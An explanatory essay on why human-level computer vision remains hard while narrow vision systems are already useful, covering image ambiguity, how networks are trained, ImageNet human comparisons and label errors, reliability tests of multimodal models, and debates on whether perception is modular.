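# Why human-level computer vision is hard although narrow vision systems are already useful

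## Computer vision and the three claims at issue

Computer vision is the use of machines to extract information about the world from images or video. Researchers have worked on it for more than fifty years, drawing on optics, neuroscience and psychology as well as computer science, and it is now widely used. Software reads number plates, checks manufactured parts, identifies people by their irises and finds faces in photographs. Nayar (2022), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lists these uses and a dozen more, and notes that no system is yet as versatile as human sight, though many are more precise and reliable at their particular tasks. People who try to explain this disagree about whether vision requires intelligence, how early partial vision becomes useful, and whether anyone can predict when human-level vision will arrive.

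### What a camera delivers and what people want from it

A camera records a scene as numbers. In an example Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give their students at Stanford, a colour photograph is a block of 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, making 1.44 million values in total. No single value represents a dog or a door, and all of them can change when the camera moves, even if the scene stays the same.

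How a vision system uses the numbers depends on the task. *Classification* gives a whole image a label from a list, such as "street" or "kitchen". *Detection* finds each object of interest and marks its place, usually with a rectangle called a bounding box. *Segmentation* is finer and assigns each pixel to an object or region, such as a cyclist or the road behind. *Tracking* follows each object from frame to frame in a video, so that a cyclist who passes behind a van still counts as the same cyclist on the other side.

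Some recent systems do several of these jobs at once. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", outlines every matching object and tracks each one through a video. On the team's own image benchmark, the model reached 74% of the estimated human score. Meta has since released an update, SAM 3.1.

*Question answering* is more open-ended. A multimodal model, a large AI model that takes images as well as text, gets a question in ordinary language and usually answers in text. One question from the test in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To reach the answer, four, a system has to find the mugs, tell front from back, notice the steam, match it to the right mugs and count.

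The names of these tasks can mislead. In *Tutorial*, a lecture at an MIT summer course, Barbu (2018) warned that "object detection" covers only a small part of what people do when they look at something. A person can name thousands of objects in a scene, along with their parts and properties, while a detector draws a box around an object and labels it with one word. Barbu gave the example of a stone axe he had bought, which was some 250,000 years old. Software of the time could outline the axe, but no detector existed for its sharp edge or for the part that best fits the hand, and a captioning program had described it as a half-eaten apple. That mistake reflects the software of the time, but it is still useful to check exactly which task a result is about.

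### Why one image fits many scenes

Even a perfect reading of the numbers would leave a problem, because the world has three dimensions and the image has two. The simplest camera shows why. In a pinhole camera, as Fleck, in *Computer Vision*, explains, light passes through a small hole and forms an upside-down picture on a sensor behind it. Similar triangles fix the size of that picture:

h = f × H / Z

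Here H is the height of the object, Z its distance from the hole, f the distance from the hole to the sensor, and h the height of the image. If f is 20 millimetres, a cactus 0.3 metres tall and 2 metres away makes an image 20 × 0.3 / 2 = 3 millimetres high. So does a cactus 6 metres tall and 40 metres away, since 20 × 6 / 40 = 3.

The cactus example comes from a Mississippi State University teaching page, which calls the problem inherently insoluble. The image gives only the ratio of the cactus's height to its distance (0.15 in both cases), and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. According to a companion page from the university, the plant could be tiny and inches away, or enormous and miles away. A better algorithm does not help by itself, because the missing information never reached the sensor.

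The colour and brightness of a pixel are also unreliable guides to the surface it shows. A pixel's value is roughly the amount of light falling on the surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects. A value of 40 could come from a pale surface that reflects 80% of a dim light of 50, or from a dark one that reflects 20% of a strong light of 200. Ted Adelson's checker-shadow illusion exploits this. Two squares of a chequerboard have identical pixel values, yet one looks black and the other, which lies in a shadow, looks white. Rodney Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III* (2018) uses the illusion to explain how a few strips of tape led a car's vision system to mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stop sign's red colour does not rule out such a mistake, because a red object does not reliably produce red pixel values. People see steady colours only because their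 brains correct for the lighting.

To choose among the possible scenes, a person or a machine needs something beyond the single image, such as an assumption or a second view. Nayar shows a photograph of a mound with a small crater on top. When the photograph is turned upside down, it looks like a crater with a small mound inside, because viewers assume that light comes from above. A second view helps because near objects shift more than far ones. If the pinhole camera moves half a metre sideways, the image of the near cactus shifts by 5 millimetres and that of the far one by only a quarter of a millimetre.

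Engineers can also set up the scene so that the missing quantity is known in advance. If the camera is fixed 2 metres from a conveyor belt, an image 3 millimetres high must come from an object 30 centimetres tall. Much industrial vision relies on arrangements like this. Factories can also control the lighting, which Nayar notes permits very efficient and accurate ways of recovering shape. Barbu made a similar point about roads, where the surface is mostly grey, the painted lines come in a few patterns and the cars keep their shape.

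### Why seeing feels easy

People resolve visual ambiguities all day without noticing. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor and a leading figure in the field since before the era of neural networks, thinks this is why the difficulty of vision surprised researchers. In a July 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that most human visual processing is unconscious, and that its effortlessness makes it seem easy to program. People are aware of the struggle when they prove a theorem or play chess. But a very large part of the cerebral cortex, in humans and other primates, is devoted to vision, which suggests that the task is harder than it feels.

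Fridman suggested to Malik that vision researchers make the same mistake "time and time again". Malik agreed. He said early researchers had an excuse, because every part of AI looked easy then, but that the mistake is "much less excusable" today. He blamed the "fallacy of the successful first step". In many vision problems, he said, half of the solution takes a minute, 90% takes a day, 99% may take five years, and 99.99% may not come in one's lifetime. The figures are a rule of thumb, and Malik offered no data for them. If they are even roughly right, a promising demonstration is poor evidence of when the finished system will arrive.

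There is newer evidence that the effort a task takes people is a bad guide to how hard it is for machines. When Kelly and colleagues compared people with 18 current models on questions meant to be easy, people did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%). The models did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Only the order of the categories is meaningful, because the two groups answered different sets of questions and Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that caused models to make mistakes. That order is what one would expect from Malik's account.

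### How a network learns to see, and how it errs

Researchers once tried to write templates by hand that described what a dog looks like. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that these templates failed because real dogs vary so much. A dog may be a poodle or a German shepherd, face the camera or stand side-on, and wear a bandana. Modern systems learn from examples instead. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the pixel values of an image and produces a score for each possible label. During training, a program compares the scores with the label that a person gave the image, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over a very large number of images. The developers then test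 the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training.

The method needs many labels. For ImageNet, the collection that made the method succeed, Li and her collaborators gathered 15 million images in 21,841 categories. Between 2007 and 2009, they hired about 50,000 people in 167 countries to label and check the images. In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

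A network trained this way does well on images like those it learned from. It can do much worse under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training images and the ones it is given in use. Carion and colleagues scored SAM 3 by average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing the boxes well. The model scored 56.4 on a standard set of everyday photographs and 15.2 on a collection from specialized domains. Some of that drop comes from the specialists' vocabulary, which Carion and colleagues say is outside the model's present scope, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar images alone. After extra training on only ten examples, the score on the specialized collection rose to 36.5.

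Developers can often repair a shift that they know about. In another experiment, the same team withheld all food and drink images from training, then added examples that AI systems had labelled without human help. The results eventually matched those from human-checked labels. A shift that nobody has noticed is more dangerous. Barbu gives the example of reading X-rays, where a doctor may miss any given cancer with some probability, while a machine that is accurate on average may miss one kind of cancer every time because it never learned about it. The contrast is a little too neat, because people also make systematic errors, such as visual illusions, which Barbu himself points out persist even when people know the truth. His warning still applies to medical use.

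Detectors make two kinds of error. A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a real object that the system fails to report, and a *false alarm*, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there. A detector gives each candidate a confidence score and reports those above a chosen threshold, so raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Suppose that 10,000 parts pass a camera and 100 of them have scratches. With a low threshold, the system might catch 95 of the scratched parts but also flag 5% of the sound ones. That is 495 false alarms, so about five in every six flagged parts are fine. With a higher threshold, false alarms might fall to 50 while missed scratches rise from 5 to 30. The better setting depends on how much worse a missed scratch is than an unnecessary second inspection. Overall accuracy doesn't help with this choice, because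 a system that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

Training can lower both error rates at once. Carion and colleagues trained their model with extra phrases naming plausible things that were absent from each image. With 30 such phrases per image, the model's score for judging whether a thing was in the image rose from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

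### Separability, early usefulness and a judgeable development range

*Separability* is the claim that vision, or a stated part of it, can reach a given level without general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. SAM 3 shows what this might look like in practice. Its designers did not build it for requests that need reasoning. For those, they had a multimodal model turn the request into simple noun phrases, pass them to SAM 3, inspect the outlines it returned and try again if they were wrong. This put seeing and reasoning in different programs, but the separation was incomplete because the multimodal model could also take in images.

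*Early usefulness* is the claim that narrow vision systems, each built for one visual task under stated conditions, are worth building long before machines see as well as people or other primates. Nayar's most modest example is the optical mouse. It contains a complete vision system, which uses a low-resolution camera with a very high frame rate to track the texture of the desk and work out how the mouse has moved. The system does this without needing to recognize anything.

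The claim of a *judgeable development range* is that someone can name, on good grounds, a span of years within which a vision system of stated ability will arrive. The span may be wide, but it has to rule out some years.

The three claims are logically independent, although they are often made together and are easy to confuse. Only separability would hold if vision needed no general intelligence, but every paying job required nearly flawless vision, which depended on a new idea whose arrival nobody could predict. Only early usefulness would hold if full vision required general intelligence and nobody could predict when it or any lesser system would arrive, but a factory could still save money with a working scratch detector. Only predictability would hold if vision were impossible without general intelligence and partial systems cost more than they saved, but progress followed a trend steady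 enough to extrapolate.

Evidence for one claim can still bear on another. If human-level vision requires general intelligence, any forecast of it is at least as uncertain as forecasts of general intelligence. Narrow systems may also speed up the development of better ones if they make money early.

Judgments about separability also depend on where vision is taken to end. Malik told Fridman that his Tesla had once responded wrongly to a skateboarder because it could not predict what the skateboarder would do. He counts that kind of prediction as part of perception, which he thinks blends into cognition with no clear border. In 2020 he was pessimistic about fully autonomous driving in the near future because a tiny share of cases would require sophisticated reasoning. Someone who draws the line earlier would say that the car saw the skateboarder well enough but reasoned badly, so the case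 would not count against separability. Malik's own position is that how much such errors matter depends on the application. A mistake at 60 miles per hour can kill someone, while a few wrong pictures in an image search hurt nobody.

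## What "human-level vision" means and how it is measured

A machine has human-level vision if it matches the performance of a specified group of people on a specified range of visual tasks, under specified viewing conditions and by a specified measure. Claims that a machine has reached human level often leave out some of these details, although changing any one of them can change the conclusion.

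### The four choices

People differ in how well they do the same visual task. In the best-known comparison, one person got 5.1% of the images wrong and another 12.0%, and one network's error rate fell between theirs. Some test-makers don't record enough about their volunteers to let anyone study such differences. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a text benchmark that has answers from 189 US and UK residents aged 19 to 78 but no information about individuals, so nobody can compare a model with any particular group of them.

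The weaknesses a test reveals depend on its tasks. A network may beat most people at telling dog breeds apart and still overlook a quill in someone's hand. Benchmarks such as BabyVision and HumanSightBench focus on things that people find easy. Human performance also depends on viewing conditions, such as whether people see a picture for a fifth of a second or can study it for several minutes and look up examples.

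The choice of measure causes the most confusion. Suppose that a person and a machine each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly. Their *average accuracy* is the same. Now both go through the pictures again. If the person misses the same ten and the machine misses a different ten, the person has been right both times on 90 pictures and the machine on only 80, so the person has higher *reliability*. The two also may not *make the same errors*, since the machine may fail on clear pictures of stop signs and the person on blurred pictures of birds. Even a machine that matched the person in all these ways might lack *indistinguishability*, because a judge might be able to tell its answers from a person's by their wording or by their mention of things that people wouldn't bother to mention.

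### How one person's score became the human score on ImageNet

The best-known claims of superhuman vision come from the annual ImageNet contest. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The systems could give five labels for each test image, and their top-5 error was the share of images for which the official label was not among the five. According to Nayar, the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

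To see what these numbers meant, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gave people the same task. Each person saw a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that a relevant category existed. The comparison therefore relied on two people who had practised. One trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.022). The other person trained on only 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of that person's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. Labelling took about a minute per image on average,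 though some breeds of dog, bird or monkey took several minutes.

People soon called the 5.1% error rate "human-level performance". In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported a network with an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They described it as, to their knowledge, the first published case of a machine surpassing people on this challenge. The margin is too small to show much, because the human figure rests on 76 errors in 1,500 images, and sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. Later winners were clearly below that range. ResNet won in 2015 with 3.57%, which people sometimes called "super-human", and the last winner of the classification track reached 2.25% in 2017.

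He and colleagues warned at the time that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognizing objects in general. They noted that the contest suited machines in one respect, because it included about 120 kinds of dog. It is also unclear which human score a machine should have to beat. Of the 204 images that both of Russakovsky's annotators labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%. That error rate is optimistic for two people working together, because it assumes they would always settle on the right answer when they disagreed, but it is close to the 2017 winner's.

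### What relabelling did to the claim

A more basic problem is that the contest scored agreement with a label, and the label could be wrong. When Russakovsky and colleagues inspected the mistakes of GoogLeNet and their better annotator, they found only about five wrong labels in 1,500 images. Later checks found many more problems. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) found that for nearly 40% of images, people selected another label at least as often as the official one. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a relabelling of 625 categories in which about 40% of the images needed several labels and about 5% had no correct label.

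*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough relabelling, which covered all 50,000 validation images and aimed to put a box around every immediately visible object. Using these annotations, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong and finds several labelled objects in a further 30% of images. An older relabelling puts the share of wrong labels at 15.7%. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. This 14% disagreement between careful relabellers is much larger than the three-point gap between the human annotator and the 2017 winner.

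These figures can't be used to correct the contest results, because they describe the validation images and the contest used separate test images. Another reason is that a system with five guesses can include a wrong official label along with the right one. But if the test labels were wrong about as often as the validation labels, a system with an error rate of 2.25% must have reproduced many of the wrong ones. A network trained on a million labels collected in the same way may learn their quirks. A person with 13 examples per category has much less chance to, so part of the machine's advantage may come from predicting the label rather than recognizing what is in the image.

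Wrong labels also lower machines' scores. Guo cites a 2022 study by Vasudevan and colleagues, which found that roughly half of the errors still counted against top models were not genuine mistakes. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images by ImageNet's own procedure, and every model they tried was less accurate on them. Networks seem to have overtaken one well-practised person at predicting ImageNet labels some time between 2015 and 2017, but the contest can't support a much broader claim.

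### Whether people and machines make the same errors

The same experiment gives a rough answer about errors. On the 1,500 images, GoogLeNet made 102 errors and the better annotator 76, and they shared 30. If the errors had been unrelated, one would expect 102 × 76 / 1,500, or about 5, in common. A standard way to express this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

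The network and one person agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 92.1% of images. Chance alone would give 88.8%, so κ is about 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The same calculation for the two people, on the 204 images they had in common, gives about 0.23. These values suggest that the network's errors resembled one person's about as much as another person's did, but the comparison is weak because the two people shared only five errors, two of them on images with wrong labels.

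A person and a network may have trouble with the same images for different reasons. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed about 21% of GoogLeNet's errors, and none of the person's, to small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem. Another 13% of the network's errors involved photographs with colour or contrast filters. The person had most trouble telling similar species and breeds apart, which accounted for 37% of human errors and 7% of the network's. A further 24% of human errors came from not knowing that a category was on the list, and more practice would presumably have prevented many of these. Researchers have since made finer, trial-by-trial comparisons with monkeys as well as people.

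### Humanity's First Exam and the reliability of current models

Current models do so well on average that small differences in accuracy can hide large differences in reliability. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues released Humanity's First Exam to measure reliability. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the same task and difficulty. Images accompany 316 of the prompts. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every prompt six times, without search or code.

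The main score is an estimate of how often a model would be right every time if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times, 16 tries in all. If a model answered a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The score for the family is the product of these values for its four prompts. Take a model that answers three of the prompts correctly six times out of six and the fourth only five times. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. The fourth prompt contributes C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. With only three correct answers out of six on one prompt, the family would score zero.

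On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When all 16 tries had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%. Scores on the 51 vision families were lower still:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
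| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ninth) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (last) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

Almost every model solved at least one prompt in every family at least once. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on just one of the four prompts.

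Most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the wrong answers by cause and put the share at 73%, and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put it at 72%. Both judges were also among the models under test, so these shares are approximate. Prompts with images made up 58% of the exam, so perceptual errors were more common than the mix of questions would suggest. The largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element.

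Longer reasoning improved vision scores only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its every-time score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. One plausible explanation is that a model can recheck a sum by reasoning longer, but longer reasoning cannot recover a detail the model never took in from the picture.

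People did best on vision and models did worst on it, and this contrast largely holds for narrower kinds of task. Across 19 of them, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

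### Whether the exam puts models below people

The human data do not establish that people are reliable on these questions and models are not. Four people answered each seed prompt, once each, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds in the final exam. The top five models did better on a single try, although their figure also covers the variants. The human participants did not see the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human score for the 16-try test, a limit that Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

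By a rough calculation, the missing human score could be anywhere from about 21% to 90.8%, depending on how much people's errors cluster. The low figure assumes that errors are independent from one try to the next, so the chance of 16 successes in a row is 0.908 to the 16th power. Every model in the table except the last would easily beat that. But people's errors probably do cluster, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did. For Astra, independence gives 0.978 to the 16th power, or 70%, but it scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. The high figure assumes that everyone who solved a seed could also solve its variants every time. The top five models scored 80.5% to 92.4%, almost entirely within this range, so the overall results can't show whether people or the best models are more reliable.

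The choice of questions also makes the comparison harder. A seed qualified only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries, and the variants had to pass a similar test. The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail at everyday visual tasks. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which only partly solves the problem because models from different companies tend to fail on the same prompts. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

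The selection of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues dropped every seed question that fewer than three of the four people solved, so the human score on the ones they kept could not be lower than 75%. On all 315 candidates it was 80.3%, lower than one would expect for questions that are supposed to be easy for people. Some of the errors were clerical slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, and would not reflect people's eyesight.

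Choosing questions because models fail them can also fill a test with wrong answer keys. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in Guo's study got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Kelly and colleagues had better protection against this problem. Besides the human check, they removed 115 families in an audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and other faults. Claude Fable 5.2 later flagged only 3% of the models' wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. Wrong answer keys are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

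The best evidence of a human advantage in vision comes from the seeds that all four people solved. On the vision seeds in that group, the 18 models averaged 81% on a single try. That average includes weak models, and the people's score is perfect partly because the group contains only seeds they all solved. A fifth person might have missed some. Even so, all four people answered these visual questions correctly, usually in about a minute, and current models still sometimes get them wrong. A model that answers one correctly once may not do so every time. Measuring how common such questions are in ordinary life, and how reliably people answer them, would require a random sample of visual tasks and a human retest.

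### Turing-like tests of vision

Testing whether AI answers are indistinguishable from human ones takes a different kind of experiment, because there may be no correct answer to score. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges took part in 72,191 trials across the six tasks. In each trial, a judge saw one answer and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. Half of the answers came from people.

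The team's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes three vision tasks. One was to name the main colour of an image, and another was to give three single words for what it showed. For the third, the answer was a pattern of eye movements, either recorded from people with an eye tracker or generated by a model. The score is the average of the share of human answers that judges recognized as human and the share of machine answers that they recognized as machine-made. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect judgment gives 100%.

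Human judges did only a little better than guessing. For the three-word descriptions, they recognized 53% of the human answers and 63% of the machine ones, an average of 58%. They also averaged 58% for colours and about 57% for eye movements. In the description task, a detector called Detectron passed for human in 49% of trials, and the next best system did so in 35%. When the multimodal model GPT-4o did all six tasks, the judges' averages ranged from 44% for the descriptions, where they were wrong more often than right, to 56% for eye movements.

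Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine answers found differences that human judges missed. They averaged 81% for descriptions and about 80% for eye movements, but did worse than people for colours. The comparison was uneven because the human judges had no such training. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in a follow-up test with feedback, the classifiers still did better than people on descriptions and eye movements.

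A program can therefore easily tell a machine from a person even when a human judge can't, so any claim that the two are indistinguishable has to specify the judge. Human judges can be weak at this with eye movements. People still did no better than 50% when the team placed the same pattern of eye movements on unrelated images, so a machine that fools them on this task has not passed a demanding test.

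Passing for human is also different from being right. Zhang and colleagues describe a half-hidden dog that a person and a machine both mistake for a wolf, an error that makes the machine a good imitation of the person. A machine can also imitate people fairly well without much visual ability. In the colour task, a simple baseline that worked from an image's average colour content passed for a person in 34% of trials.

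## Seeing without general intelligence, and intelligence without sight

Three premises support the view that vision can be separated from general intelligence. First, much of seeing can be specified as a task without mentioning beliefs or reasoning. Second, human brains carry out a good part of this task without using what the person knows. Third, some people with brain damage or blindness, and some animals and machines, have either sight or reasoning without the other. Together these premises suggest that engineers can build vision up to some level without building general intelligence. It is harder to say how high that level is, because each premise covers only part of what people do when they see.

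### What vision has to work out

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full explanation of any information-processing system has three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level, the *computational theory*, states what the machine does and why. A register adds because addition is defined by the same rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which may differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and a register adds with transistors.

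Marr took the top-level task of vision to be deriving facts about the world from images, above all the shapes and positions of things. He proposed three stages. The *primal sketch* records where brightness changes in the image and what pattern the changes form. The *2½-D sketch* records the depth and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer. The *3-D model* describes an object's shape independently of viewpoint. For a mug, the primal sketch would record its outline and markings, the 2½-D sketch would record the curve of the side facing the viewer, and the 3-D model would describe a cylinder with a handle. None of these stages requires knowing what a mug is for. Vision still needs assumptions, since one image fits many scenes, but Marr looked for assumptions that are generally true of the physical world.

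Most of Marr's colleagues thought recognition was so hard that it required every possible kind of information. One program of the 1970s found a telephone in a picture by using the facts that desks have telephones on them and that telephones are black. Marr doubted this approach, in large part because of a 1973 lecture by Elizabeth Warrington on patients with damage to the parietal lobes of the brain. Patients with damage on the right could recognise a water pail from the side and knew what it was for, but when they saw one from above, they denied it could be a pail. Patients with damage on the left often had no language and could not name an object or state its purpose, but they could convey that they saw its shape correctly, even from odd angles.

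Marr concluded that vision alone can provide the shape of an object that the viewer doesn't recognise. The patients described in the lecture support a fairly narrow version of this, that someone can see an object's shape without knowing its name or use. Such a person may still reason well about other matters, so these cases don't show that vision is separate from general intelligence.

### An illusion that survives its explanation

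The brain might still draw on beliefs to carry out a task that one can describe without them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception mostly does not, because perceptual systems are *modules*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine criteria. A module

- deals with a restricted subject matter;
- runs automatically;
- keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness;
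- works fast, in half a second or less;
- uses only its inputs and its own stored information;
- gives fairly simple outputs ("dog" rather than "proton");
- has its own brain circuitry;
- breaks down in characteristic ways;
- develops on a characteristic schedule.

A system needs most of these features to an appreciable degree, but some matter more than others. The restriction on information, which Fodor called *encapsulation*, is more or less essential.

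Fodor thought that forming beliefs is different. Anything a person knows might turn out to bear on a question, as when a fact from botany settles a dispute in astronomy, so reasoning can't work from a closed store of information. He concluded, pessimistically for psychology, that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anybody understands it. The implication for machine vision is more hopeful, because if seeing is encapsulated and reasoning isn't, researchers could make progress on sight without understanding reasoning.

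The standard test case is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that spread outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with fins that fold back along it. A viewer who measures the lines learns that they are equal, but they still look unequal. Zenon Pylyshyn stressed in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999) that the illusion persists even though the viewer fully accepts the correction, which is exactly the fact that ought to matter.

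Pylyshyn's claim was narrower than Fodor's. He called a process *cognitively penetrable* if a person's beliefs or goals can alter its result in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, since a new fact can change the answer. He held that *early vision*, the part of vision that produces a three-dimensional description of visible surfaces, is not penetrable. On his account, knowledge can affect what a person sees only before early vision starts, by directing attention to a place or a property, and after it finishes, by helping to identify what is there. For example, a viewer may use anything he knows about Ms Jones's habits and whereabouts to recognise her.

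This matters for whether vision can be separated from general intelligence, because most users want a vision system to name and judge things, and Pylyshyn leaves most of that work open to influence from what the viewer knows. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that the processes Pylyshyn considered closed to this influence are at best one component of perception. Newen and Vetter (2016) describe another defender of impenetrability who limits the closed part to brain areas active in the first 100 milliseconds, and others who extend it to all visual processing.

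Western adults are more susceptible to the illusion than adults in many other cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune. One explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular rooms learn to see angles like the illusion's as the edges of walls and floors. If so, years of experience shape the visual system, even though learning a new fact can't correct the illusion. Similarly, a trained neural network's weights reflect millions of human judgements, but the network can't look anything up while it labels a picture. A visual system may therefore work separately from general intelligence even if it didn't develop separately from it.

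### Whether knowledge changes what people see

Psychologists have long reported that beliefs and desires alter perception. In a well-known 1947 experiment, children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and poor children judged them larger than rich children did. Such findings became common again after a lull. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995, including reports that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks and that desirable objects look closer. They argued that none of this work gives compelling evidence, because a few flaws in the experiments can explain the results.

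An eye defect that stretched everything El Greco saw can't explain why he painted elongated figures, though some people once supposed it did. The defect would have stretched his canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl's neatest test applied this reasoning to a report that recalling an unethical act makes the world look darker. In the original study, people rated the brightness of a room with a number. Firestone and Scholl had people match it to one of several grey patches instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should have vanished. It remained, so it can't have come from how the room looked.

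Other effects had more ordinary causes. When researchers told people that the heavy backpack held monitoring equipment, its effect on judgements of steepness disappeared, which suggests that the original volunteers had guessed what the experimenters wanted. Throwing a heavy ball at a target raised estimates of its distance only when the instructions invited people to consider non-visual factors. In another study, a Black face looked darker than a White one of equal average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two pictures until most viewers thought the faces were of the same race, and people still judged the Black face darker. Differences in shading can therefore produce the effect, although race might also have contributed in the original pictures.

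These follow-ups explain away several well-known findings, and the burden of proof seems to have shifted. But they can't show that every reported effect has an ordinary explanation, and Firestone and Scholl admit that there are fewer direct tests of attention.

Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*, tried to meet the challenge with measures that people can't easily bias. One is *sensitivity*, written d′, which separates how well someone detects a thing from how readily they say yes:

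d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a viewer reports a faint shape in 84% of the pictures that contain it and 16% of those that don't. Then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If a hint only makes the viewer more willing to say yes, the rates might rise to 93% and 31%, and d′ would still be about 2. A rise in d′ means the viewer has become better at telling the two kinds of picture apart.

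Vetter and colleagues cite experiments in which hearing a word or natural sound that matched a hidden picture made people more sensitive to the picture, as measured by d′. In other experiments, people looked at photographs reduced to black and white blotches, which are hard to make out, and those who had already seen the full photograph were more sensitive to edges in the blotches. Pupils shrink more at pictures containing the sun than at equally bright pictures with a moon. Activity in the first visual areas of the cortex also depends on whether a person is classifying an animal as a dog or as a mammal.

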